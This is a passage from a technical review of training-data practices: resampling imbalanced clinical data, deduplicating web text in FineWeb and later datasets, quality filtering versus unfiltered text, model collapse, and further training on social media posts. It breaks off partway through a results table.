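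In one of their datasets, 4% of the 45,431 people had undiagnosed diabetes, so balancing should multiply the odds by 24 and give a calibration intercept of about −3.2. XGBoost's intercepts were close to that, at −3.27 after oversampling and −3.42 after undersampling. Undersampling also raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184, which is worse than the 0.038 from giving everyone a risk of 4%.

Balancing improved the AUC in only one case, where undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care. Andersen and colleagues suggest that with 3.7 million measurements, discarding most of the normal ones may have usefully changed the trees' splits. But the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on how many of the flagged cases are real, fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

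The simple correction does not work for SMOTE. In the diabetes data, the intercept after SMOTE was −1.81, so dividing the odds by 24 would have made the predicted risks too low. SMOTE changes the characteristics of patients with the event as well as their number, and no single factor can undo that. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) confirmed that the correction fails after SMOTE for two kinds of tree ensemble on five public tables.

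Liu also found that SMOTE worsened calibration only slightly. The average gap between predicted risks and observed rates rose from 0.052 to 0.061 with SMOTE, and to 0.186 with undersampling. Four of the five tables were only mildly imbalanced, with at least 23% of rows in the smaller class, which probably explains part of the difference from the clinical results. On the fifth, where the smaller class made up 1.4% of rows, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, because a balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample had the same distorted event rate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training set's size from that of the event rate.

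Recalibration, which fits a new mapping from predicted to observed risks on held-out data, reduced the gap after SMOTE to 0.021. SMOTE had improved ranking, raising the AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but the recalibrated models scored 0.848, partly because Liu had to reserve some training data for recalibration. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so the result does not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

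Recalibration does not always work either. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 situations with learners that included random forests, XGBoost and support vector machines. Models trained without balancing were always calibrated at least as well as those trained with it, and adjusting the intercept did not always fix the balanced models' calibration. That adjustment multiplies all the predicted odds by the same factor, so balancing must sometimes have distorted the predictions in other ways too. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) reached a similar conclusion about Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a model's scores and was the method behind Liu's best result. They advise using it after undersampling only if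 it would also have calibrated a model trained on all the data.

### When rebalancing helps

Balancing can improve yes-or-no decisions when the cut-off stays at a predicted probability of 50%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues studied data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. At that cut-off, logistic regression without balancing detected only 31% of the malignant tumours. Balancing raised this to around 70% but lowered the share of benign tumours that the model correctly cleared from 96% to about 76%. Lowering the original model's cut-off to 19%, the rate of malignancy in the training data, gave similar results and kept its risk estimates accurate.

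Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, compared balancing the data with moving the classification cut-off on 73 imbalanced tables. Without balancing, the boosted-tree learner CatBoost had an F1 score of 0.444 with a 50% cut-off and 0.532 with a cut-off chosen on validation data. After SMOTE, it scored 0.529. Moving the cut-off also needs no retraining.

Weaker learners benefited more from balancing. A small neural network scored 0.188 with a 50% cut-off, 0.303 with a tuned one and 0.411 after SMOTE, which also raised its AUC from 0.673 to 0.804. A single decision tree's AUC rose from 0.790 to 0.808. Elor and Averbuch-Elor could not explain why weak learners gain and strong ones do not. Both learners stayed well below the AUC of 0.889 that CatBoost reached without balancing, so switching to a stronger learner, where possible, helped more.

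Many earlier studies may have favoured SMOTE because most of them used weak learners or a fixed cut-off. Some also chose SMOTE's settings using the test data. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor did the same, SMOTE appeared to help every learner, but when they chose the settings on validation data, it did not clearly improve XGBoost or CatBoost. They still recommend balancing where nobody can change the cut-off, as in some older software. For a strong learner with a fixed cut-off, duplicating rare cases at random worked about as well as SMOTE.

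## Removing duplicates from web text: the FineWeb experiments

Removing duplicates from web text can fail to help even when the copies are real, whereas in tables it did most harm when an algorithm mistook distinct rows for copies. The clearest evidence comes from FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset that the company Hugging Face built for pre-training, the long first stage of training a language model on broad text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that removing duplicates across the whole collection barely improved a model, while removing far fewer of them improved it clearly.

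FineWeb draws on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly publishes snapshots of the public web. Each snapshot is a new crawl, so a page that stays online can appear in dozens of them. Mirror sites, aggregators and templates add more copies within each snapshot.

### The case against duplicates

Duplicate text uses up computing time and makes a model more likely to memorise. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues in which removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. The removal also reduced the overlap between training and validation text, an overlap that inflates held-out scores.

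The harm depends on how often the text repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data in which 90% of the tokens came from documents used once and 10% from a smaller pool used many times. Their largest model had 344 million parameters and about 6.9 billion training tokens. Its held-out loss was highest when the pool held about 4.5 million tokens, each used about 155 times. With that pool, the model did no better than one trained without repeats using two-thirds of the compute. A larger pool repeated a few times generally did less harm, as did a tiny pool repeated thousands of times. Chudnovsky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which repeating an entire dataset up to about four times did almost no harm. Removing the second or third copy of a page may therefore help little.

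### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Many copies differ by a date or a menu, so a search for identical pages misses them. MinHash, a method from 1997, finds pages that share most of their wording. Suppose a letting agent advertises a "bright flat near the station with two rooms and a balcony" on one site and changes "balcony" to "garden" on another. Each text contains seven runs of five consecutive words, called 5-grams. Six of these appear in both texts and each text has one of its own, so the texts share 6 of 8 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of s = 75%.

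Comparing billions of pages pair by pair in this way is impractical, so MinHash reduces each page to a short list of numbers. A hash function turns each 5-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that 5-gram. For each hash function, MinHash keeps only the smallest number on each page. In the example, the smallest number across both pages is equally likely to belong to any of the eight 5-grams. If it belongs to one of the six shared 5-grams, both pages have the same minimum, and otherwise their minima differ. The minima therefore agree with probability s.

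Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions and split the resulting minima into 14 buckets of 8. Two pages match if all eight minima agree in at least one bucket, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The probability of a match is 77% for the two advertisements, 5% for pages that are 50% similar, and 98.8% for pages that are 85% similar. The procedure then joins matching pages into clusters, including pages linked only through a third page, and keeps one page at random from each cluster.

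### The FineWeb tests

Penedo and colleagues tested each processing step with an ablation, a comparison of training runs that differ in one component. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters and identical settings on equal amounts of text from different versions of the data. They trained two models on each version, with different random starting parameters and different random samples of text, and averaged their accuracy on eight benchmarks of common sense, science and general knowledge. They had chosen benchmarks on which scores varied little between samples, rose fairly steadily during training and were better than guessing at this model size.

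Most of the filtering tests used 28 billion training tokens, but the main deduplication tests used 350 billion, because small samples contain few duplicates. If a collection of 20 trillion tokens consists of 100 identical snapshots, a page in a random sample of 28 billion tokens has a 13% chance of having another copy in the sample. With 350 billion tokens, the chance is 83%.

After basic filtering, the 96 snapshots held about 36 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues first assumed that more deduplication was always better, so they applied MinHash across all snapshots. They started with the newest and worked backwards, removing every page that matched one in a snapshot they had already processed. They compared the results with RefinedWeb, an earlier public dataset whose methods they had partly followed.

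| Deduplication | Tokens left | Benchmark result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 trillion | Far below RefinedWeb |
| MinHash across all snapshots | 4 trillion | Little better than none |
| MinHash within each snapshot | 20 trillion | Matched RefinedWeb |
| Within each snapshot, then one page per web address | 5.6 trillion | Worse than within each snapshot alone |
| Within each snapshot, then one copy of each line | 4.4 trillion | Worse than within each snapshot alone |
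| Within each snapshot, then one copy of each three-line passage | 3.7 trillion | Worse than within each snapshot alone |

To find out why, the team examined 2013-48, one of the oldest snapshots. Deduplication across snapshots had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on the result and another on the kept text. According to Hugging Face's longer account, both models trained on 28 billion tokens. The model trained on the removed text did better.

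### How unique junk gains weight

Deduplication increases the share of pages that appear only once in a collection. In a made-up example, each of 96 snapshots holds the same 90 useful pages, plus 10 junk pages, such as lists of random keywords, that appear in no other snapshot. Junk makes up 10% of the collection, and deduplicating within each snapshot leaves that share unchanged. Deduplicating across snapshots keeps one copy of each useful page but all 960 junk pages, so the junk share rises to 91%.

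The order of processing determines which snapshot the junk ends up in. If deduplication starts with the newest snapshot, the useful pages survive there and only junk remains in the oldest. Starting elsewhere would move the useful pages to another snapshot, but junk would still make up 91% of the whole. The experiment on 2013-48 therefore shows the effect near its most extreme. Most of the text removed from that snapshot remained in the collection as a newer copy, but with much less weight.

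The surviving text fits this explanation. Penedo and colleagues saw more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting in the kept part of the 2013-48 snapshot than in the removed part. Hugging Face also measured the share of characters in duplicated lines. In both of the old snapshots it checked, this share was about twice as high after deduplication across snapshots as after deduplication within each one. In the discussion *Regarding to the newly updated indexes(writen as deduplication issues)*, a team member told a user who asked about the result that the last remaining text was mostly nonsensical or oddly formatted, and that pages found again in every crawl may be better ones.

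The team hypothesizes that deduplication helps mainly by removing very large clusters, some with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning out clusters of fewer than about 100 copies does harm. The tests are weaker evidence about the smaller clusters than they appear. In the example of 100 identical snapshots, a run of 350 billion tokens would contain fewer than two copies of each page on average, so the repetition would do little harm. A model trained on all 20 trillion tokens, however, could see a long-lived page up to 96 times, and Chudnovsky and colleagues found substantial harm from repetition on that scale.

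Extra copies are also useful only when it matters how often a text appears. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of state-media articles, keeps FineWeb's repeats for studying what language models train on but removes them for searching, which reduces the collection from 118 million articles to 58 million.

### Collections that are already filtered

If unique junk causes the problem, deduplicating across snapshots should do less harm once a quality filter has removed the junk. This can be tested on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Replying to underspirit in *Most of the data is duplicated?*, the FineWeb team reported that deduplicating FineWeb-Edu across snapshots left about 200 billion of its 1.3 trillion tokens. Deduplication made a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens, neither better nor worse.

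That comparison was very unlikely to show a difference. The deduplicated version had only 200 billion tokens, so at least 43% of the tokens in a 350-billion-token training run were repeats. If every page in the original version had the same number of copies, about half of the tokens in a 350-billion-token sample would also have been repeats.

A more recent test had enough unique text to avoid this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used MinHash to reduce a version of FineWeb-Edu from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. They trained 30-billion-parameter models on about 295 billion tokens each. The average score fell slightly, from 51.9 to 51.5, with gains on some benchmarks and losses on others, so the effect was again close to zero.

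Deduplication can do harm even after filtering. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares DCLM-baseline, another heavily filtered web dataset, with a version deduplicated across the whole dataset. The deduplicated version scored lower in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by 0.5 to 2 points. In the other comparison, after ten passes over the data, it scored half a point higher on one of the two measures.

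The effect of deduplication may also depend on model size. In *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), a second round of deduplication lowered the best score by one point for models with 1 billion parameters and raised it by one point for models with 7 billion. This may be because larger models memorise more easily, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

### Deduplicating everything, then repeating the best pages

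Deduplication removes copies, but it also changes how much weight each page has. Developers can separate these two effects by removing nearly all the copies and then choosing which pages to repeat. The Allen Institute for AI did this for Olmo 3, an open language model it released in 2025. Removing exact copies across all 104 snapshots cut 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion. Running MinHash separately on 32 parts of the data reduced that to 9.8 billion. The last step removed another 14% of the text by cutting repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, keeping at least one copy of each.

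The Olmo 3 team knew that this discarded the number of copies of each page, which they considered a weak sign of quality. They instead scored the remaining pages with a classifier and used the best ones up to seven times. In one example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and use the top 5% seven times. When they built a 250-billion-token training set from a pool of a trillion tokens, repeating the top 5% worked better than using the best quarter once. This result supports repeating good pages, but the team did not compare deduplication across snapshots with deduplication within them.

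*FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor to FineWeb, deduplicated all the pages in each language together. This generally helped, but the gain varied widely between languages, and some hardly improved. *FineWeb2* also recorded how many copies each page had and compared that number with how often its quality filters rejected pages. In most languages examined, the filters rejected both unique pages and the most heavily copied ones more often than those in between.

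They turned these rejection rates into weights, a step they called rehydration. They grouped pages by number of copies. Each page in the group with the lowest rejection rate appears ten times in the training data, pages in groups above the overall rate appear once, and the rest fall in between. If the overall rate were 60% and the lowest 40%, pages in a group with a rate of 50% would appear five or six times. Rehydration generally improved the models, including in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

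*K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, gave the most weight to the most copied pages, repeating those with two to five copies three times and those with more than 1,000 copies ten times. *FineWeb2* argues against this because heavily copied pages tend to be worse. The disagreement matters little for K2-V2, since pages with more than 100 copies made up only about 0.3% of its training mix. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) provides optional weights for its European Portuguese collection. These rise with the number of copies but stop rising for very large clusters, which are often spam.

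Copies are better evidence of quality when they come from separate sources. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) combined web datasets from different research groups and kept only pages that at least two groups had included. For Arabic, a model trained on these pages scored 0.161, compared with 0.154 for a model trained on the best single dataset, ArabicWeb24. But 94% of ArabicWeb24's pages remained after deduplication against the other datasets, so pages found in only one dataset can also be good if someone has selected them carefully.

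### Repeated passages and templates

Pages that differ as a whole can still share menus, legal notices or quotations. Wang and colleagues removed such passages after running MinHash on whole pages. Keeping one copy of each passage raised the average score from 51.5 to 52.1. They got 52.9 by letting the number of copies kept depend on a passage's length, L characters, and on how many times it occurred, C:

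copies kept = 1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512), rounded up.

The method always keeps at least one copy of a passage, and only one if the passage has 512 characters or more. It keeps all three copies of a 100-character sentence that occurs three times, 11 copies if the sentence occurs 33 times, and one if it occurs 300 times, when it is probably part of a template. An existing method that searches for repeated strings in separate parts of the data scored 52.8, so the advantage over that method is less convincing than the advantage over keeping one copy.

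In FineWeb, by contrast, keeping one copy of each line made models worse. The educational filter may explain the difference, since it had already removed much of the junk that would otherwise make up a larger share of the data after deduplication. FineWeb's line-based methods also removed around 80% of the tokens, while Wang and colleagues' method removed about 10% of what MinHash had left.

MinHash misses some templated pages, such as salary calculators for different states, because they share a structure but few exact phrases. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for these by converting each page to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. This removed 19% of the pages that MinHash had left, and 3-billion-parameter models trained without this step did worse. But 37.5% of the pairs that the method rated at least 99% similar were not duplicates. Requiring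 evidence from several similar pages before removing one lowered this error rate to 28%.

Whether two pages are duplicates may also depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, as models become more capable, pages with the same meaning but different wording have increasingly similar effects on training. If so, removing such pages would matter more for large models than for the small ones developers use to test data.

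## Filtering web text: when the unfiltered collection wins

Quality filtering discards pages altogether, whereas deduplication keeps at least one copy of each. Developers of language models filter heavily. The DCLM-Baseline dataset, for example, keeps about 1% of the web text it started from. Such filtering improves models when computing power limits how long they can train. But Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that large enough models trained for long enough on a fixed sample of web pages did better with no filter.

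### What filters remove and why that helps

Some filters use rules to discard pages that are in the wrong language, have few common words, or are full of symbols or repeated lines. Others use a classifier trained to distinguish a small trusted set, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages. Developers score every page with the classifier and keep those with the highest scores.

Filters also discard useful text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers may remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Gao in which aggressive filtering made models worse on a wide range of tasks, apparently because the filter's score was a poor proxy for what mattered.

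Filtering has little downside when a developer has more text than they have the computing power to train on. Suppose they have a trillion tokens, of which a fifth are good, and can train on only 100 billion. A random sample would contain 20 billion good tokens, while a perfect filter would supply 100 billion. The choice is harder if they can train on two trillion tokens, because training would go through the filtered text ten times but the whole collection only twice.

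Pilinka, Kliujeŭ and colleagues (2026), in *ReMova*, measured the benefit of filtering for translation from English into Belarusian. Their pipeline corrects common spelling errors and drops poor translations, duplicates and text that departs too far from the standard orthography. They fine-tuned three models on about 169,000 cleaned pairs of texts, and again on an equally large uncleaned set from the same sources. Cleaning raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, for all three:

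| Model | Uncleaned | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB (a dedicated translation model) | 29.23 | 31.22 |
| Gemma-4 (a general language model) | 27.78 | 31.40 |
| TranslateGemma (a language model for translation) | 28.25 | 32.63 |

Fine-tuning on the uncleaned pairs lowered TranslateGemma's score on COMET, a measure that follows human judgement more closely, from 89.6 to 87.3, while fine-tuning on the cleaned pairs raised it to 90.0. However, the comparison favours filtering, because the two sets were the same size, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training data, and because the test sentences use the same standard orthography that the pipeline enforces.

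### Five filters against no filter

Mohri and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl pages gathered before 2023, and made five filtered versions of the sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
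| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three filters and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes, starting at 15 million parameters, on each version and on the whole sample. To find the lowest loss each dataset could give, however much compute it took, they repeated the text many times and tuned the training length and weight decay. They scored the models by their average loss on three other collections: C4 (English web pages), FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia (machine-written texts).

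Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. A model with a billion parameters reached the lowest loss, 3.37, and the loss was still falling as models grew. But even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes over the sample, the smallest model seemed unlikely ever to reach a lower loss with the unfiltered text than with any of the four looser filters.

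The result is striking because the scoring did not favour unfiltered text. All three scoring collections consist of selected or machine-written text, mostly in English. Yet including the tokens that had failed the English filter, which made up 72% of the sample's tokens, lowered the loss.

The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, and may have lost because that was too little text. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered sample still won with a large enough model and enough training. Results on question-answering benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern but were much noisier, so the evidence is stronger for loss than for benchmark scores.

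### Adding junk on purpose

To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. The first was random text, made by inventing 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and joining them in random order. The second was extra web pages with the words of each page shuffled. In the most extreme mixture, the shuffled text was eight times as large as the original sample.

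Both kinds of junk raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model, however long it trained. The 330-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with most mixtures containing shuffled pages than with the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception was the most extreme mixture, where the loss was still falling when training ended at 100 billion tokens. Random strings contain nothing useful, but the harm from them also shrank as models grew. Adding a small amount, equal to 20% of the sample, even seemed to help. Mohri and colleagues suggest that it may have acted as regularisation.

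Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words occur together. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". To benefit, a model must also detect that a page is scrambled, so that it does not apply scrambled word order to normal text. It cannot do this for the first word of a page, because nothing comes before it. The 330-million-parameter model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on first words, as this explanation predicts.

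### Why capacity matters

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why junk harms small models more than large ones. A linear model receives a list of numbers x, compresses it to r numbers, and builds its prediction from those. The number r is called the rank and stands for the model's capacity. The data come from several tasks whose inputs do not overlap, so the input always reveals which task it belongs to. Each task has one pattern to learn. With unlimited data, the lowest possible error is

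noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …,

where the σ² are the strengths of the patterns in descending order. A model of rank r captures the r strongest patterns and misses the rest. If the tasks have unrelated outputs, a pattern's strength is the task's share of the data times the variance that the pattern accounts for.

Suppose junk makes up 60% of the data, useful task A 25% and useful task B 15%, and each pattern accounts for the same variance.

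| Rank | Patterns learned from all the data | Patterns learned after removing the junk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Junk | A |
| 2 | Junk and A | A and B |
| 3 | Junk, A and B | A and B |

At ranks 1 and 2, the junk takes up capacity that a useful task needs. At rank 3, there is enough capacity for everything, so the junk does no harm.

This explains only half of the experimental result. In the mathematical model, a large enough network does equally well with or without the junk, but in the experiments it did better with the discarded text. The proof assumes unlimited data, so filtering can never leave too little. A real filtered sample is finite, and the discarded pages probably share vocabulary, facts and grammar with the pages that are kept. Once a model is large enough to fit the junk too, the extra examples of those shared patterns can lower its error.

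### From ten billion tokens to the full crawl

The advantage of unfiltered text took longer to appear in larger samples. Mohri and colleagues trained the billion-parameter model on unfiltered text and recorded when it beat the best loss that RefinedWeb text could give after any amount of training. This took about one epoch with a sample of 670 million tokens, about three with 2 billion, and about ten with 10 billion. The largest of these samples was 15 times the size of the smallest and needed roughly 150 times as much training.

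A larger sample also gives the filter more good text to keep. RefinedWeb's 13% share comes to about 87 million tokens in the smallest sample and 1.3 billion in the largest, so the filtered text takes longer to run out. An 80-million-parameter model never reached the crossing point with the 10-billion-token sample. Larger models reached it in fewer epochs, so which collection wins depends on how fast model size grows relative to the amount of data.

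Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this relationship to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four epochs. Both extrapolations suggested that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, and ten times the level predicted by 2030 in one forecast they cite.

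The agreement between the two estimates offers limited reassurance. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would train a model of about 170 trillion parameters for four epochs or, at 600 tokens per parameter, a model of about 17 trillion parameters for roughly 40 epochs. The estimates also extrapolate a trend from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger. The fitted line has at most five points, one for each model size, so a close fit is weak evidence that the trend continues.

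Repetition is another source of doubt. When training ran for 100 epochs or more, loss sometimes rose again despite tuned weight decay, so a crossing point that needs that many epochs may never occur. The samples also contained few duplicates, since the smallest held about one token in 360,000 from the collection. The full crawl contains many copies of some pages, all of which each epoch would repeat, and heavy repetition can raise a model's loss. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but their experiments could not test this.

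They also trained only dense transformers, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and such models may be less stable on poor text. The experiments did not include fine-tuning or a planned order of training data, such as saving the best text for last. Most developers today have more raw text than they can train on, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important for them.

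### How strict a filter should be

Earlier work on models that match images with captions had found that the best filter depends on the training budget. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) started with 128 million image–caption pairs and tested a popular filter that keeps the 10% whose captions best fit their images. When training used 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million, by which point training had used each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pairs did better.

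Goyal and colleagues explain this by letting the usefulness of data decay with repetition. They assume that after k repeats the exponent c, which sets the steepness of a learning curve, shrinks to

c × (1/2)^(k/τ),

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. Suppose good pairs start with an exponent of 0.30, poor pairs start with 0.10, and τ is 4. After six repeats the good pairs' exponent is 0.106, and after seven it is 0.089. From then on, poor pairs that the model has not yet trained on reduce error more than another repeat of the good ones. The best policy is therefore to loosen the filter as the budget grows, which is also what Goyal and colleagues found when they varied how strictly they filtered.

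Language-model experiments in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* seem to favour filtering. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline gave better benchmark scores than one epoch of RefinedWeb text, a collection ten times as large that includes all of DCLM-Baseline. This required more weight decay than usual. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, ten epochs at the usual setting gave a score of 0.489, and doubling the weight decay raised it to 0.523. The same amount of DCLM-Baseline text without repetition gave 0.550, so the extra weight decay recovered just over half of the drop in score caused by repetition.

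The difference from Mohri and colleagues' result probably comes from the amount of training. These experiments never repeated the larger collection, so they could not show any benefit from further epochs on it. The paper warns that when text is much scarcer than computing power, repeating RefinedWeb a few times would probably beat repeating DCLM-Baseline many times. RefinedWeb, the more loosely filtered of the two, was also far from raw web text, since its rules had already removed most of the crawl.

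### Which measure a filter improves

A filter can raise benchmark scores without bringing the model closer to the trusted text it was meant to imitate. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered by classifiers, using several trusted sets. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But the loss on the trusted set was usually lowest with a fairly loose filter, and for some trusted sets the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

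The explanation lies in what the classifier's score measures. An ideal classifier gives a page the score

score = p_T/(p_T + p_W),

where p_T is how common such pages are in the trusted set and p_W is how common they are on the web. Suppose encyclopedia entries make up 60% of the trusted set and 30% of the web text, while quiz questions make up 10% and 1%. Encyclopedia entries score 0.67 and quiz questions 0.91. A strict filter keeps only the quiz questions, although most of the trusted set consists of encyclopedia entries. The filter thus favours pages that are unlike the ordinary web, and these happen to resemble benchmark questions.

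Training on text selected this way can work better than training on the trusted text itself. In one test, Nait Saada and colleagues treated the top 20% of their web text as a new trusted set, large enough to train on without repeats. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%, while one trained on the top 1% chosen by a second classifier, which used the set as its standard, scored 53.8%.

These experiments always had enough filtered text to avoid repetition, so they measured the benefit of filtering without its main drawback. The same condition explains a result on scrambled text that seems to conflict with that of Mohri and colleagues. Nait Saada and colleagues scrambled varying shares of a collection's documents. Models trained on collections with fewer scrambled documents mostly had a lower loss, even when tested on collections with more of them. In that experiment, scrambled documents replaced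 ordinary ones, whereas Mohri and colleagues added them to a fixed sample.

### False statements

Scrambled or irrelevant text is easy to tell apart from good text, but a false statement can look exactly like a true one. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough pages calling Copenhagen the capital of France would learn the wrong capital. They did not train a model on false statements to test this, but they did derive when a filter would help. They assume that a model answers a question in proportion to the answers in similar training examples. If a share p of those examples is correct, and the filter keeps a fraction t of the correct ones and f of the false ones, the correct share becomes

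p/(p + (1 − p) × f/t).

If 60% of the statements in a collection are correct, a filter that keeps false statements half as often as correct ones raises that share to 75%. If 94% are correct to begin with, the same filter raises the share only to 97%. A strict filter that removes correct statements more often than false ones lowers the share.

To estimate p, Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. For astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 pages per question that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it, which puts p at about 94%. The estimates for the other three subjects were similar or higher. The check was small and covered only academic subjects, and false claims may be much more common on topics such as diets or politics.

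### Machine-written text in place of human text

Text written by language models is a growing part of the web, and models trained on it can lose information about human writing. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. In the decline they called model collapse, rare content disappears first, and later generations produce text with much less variety.

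Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one in a thousand property advertisements describes a houseboat, and a model that copies the observed frequencies perfectly writes a thousand new advertisements. The chance that none of them mentions a houseboat is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a successor trained only on the new advertisements cannot write about houseboats. If each successor is trained only on its predecessor's advertisements, houseboats eventually disappear with a probability of 99.9%. Limited capacity and imperfect training add further errors.

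Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles and then on successive generations of its own output. Performance on real articles got worse when they kept none of the original text, but declined only slightly when each generation included a random 10% of it. The runs that kept some original text also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text.

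Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new web text adds to old text rather than replacing it. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of short children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, test loss rose from one generation to the next. When they kept the original stories and added each generation's output, test loss stayed level or fell. Loss still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the data with purely machine-written stories in a set as large as the accumulated one, so the amount of data does not fully explain the difference.

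Estimating an average shows why keeping the old data limits the damage. Suppose a letting agent has 100 real rents with a known standard deviation of 200 euros, so their mean is typically off by 20 euros. The agent then generates 100 artificial rents around that mean, computes a new mean, and repeats. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds 400 to the squared error on average. If the agent keeps all the data, the batch in generation i is a fraction 1/i of the total, so it adds 400/i². Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the expected squared error stays below 660 however many generations there are.

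| Generations | Typical error, replacing the data | Typical error, growing artificial set only | Typical error, keeping everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 euros | 20 euros | 20 euros |
| 10 | 63 euros | 34 euros | 25 euros |
| 100 | 200 euros | 46 euros | 26 euros |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar bound for linear regression. The bound means error stops growing, but it doesn't mean the artificial data help. In the rent example, the agent would do best using only the real rents.

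Keeping old data worked better in some experiments than in others. In a model that generates images of faces, error still rose, though much more slowly than when the old data was replaced, and minor details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, with a different model and a much smaller dataset, where quality fell quickly even though the old data was kept. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that another remedy, regularly adding new human data, prevents collapse.

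### Further training on social media posts

Training a finished model on poor text alone can also harm it. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the training of four existing language models on posts from Twitter/X. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the supposed mental effects of trivial online content, used here only as a metaphor for lower test scores. In the main experiment, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or shares. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. The models went through the text three times, followed by a short round of instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers).

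The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models, and includes two further comparisons. The reasoning test consists of harder school science questions that the model answers step by step. In the retrieval test, the model must find information in long texts. The last column is a rating of how far the model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Text used for further training | Reasoning | Retrieval | Harmful compliance |
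|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
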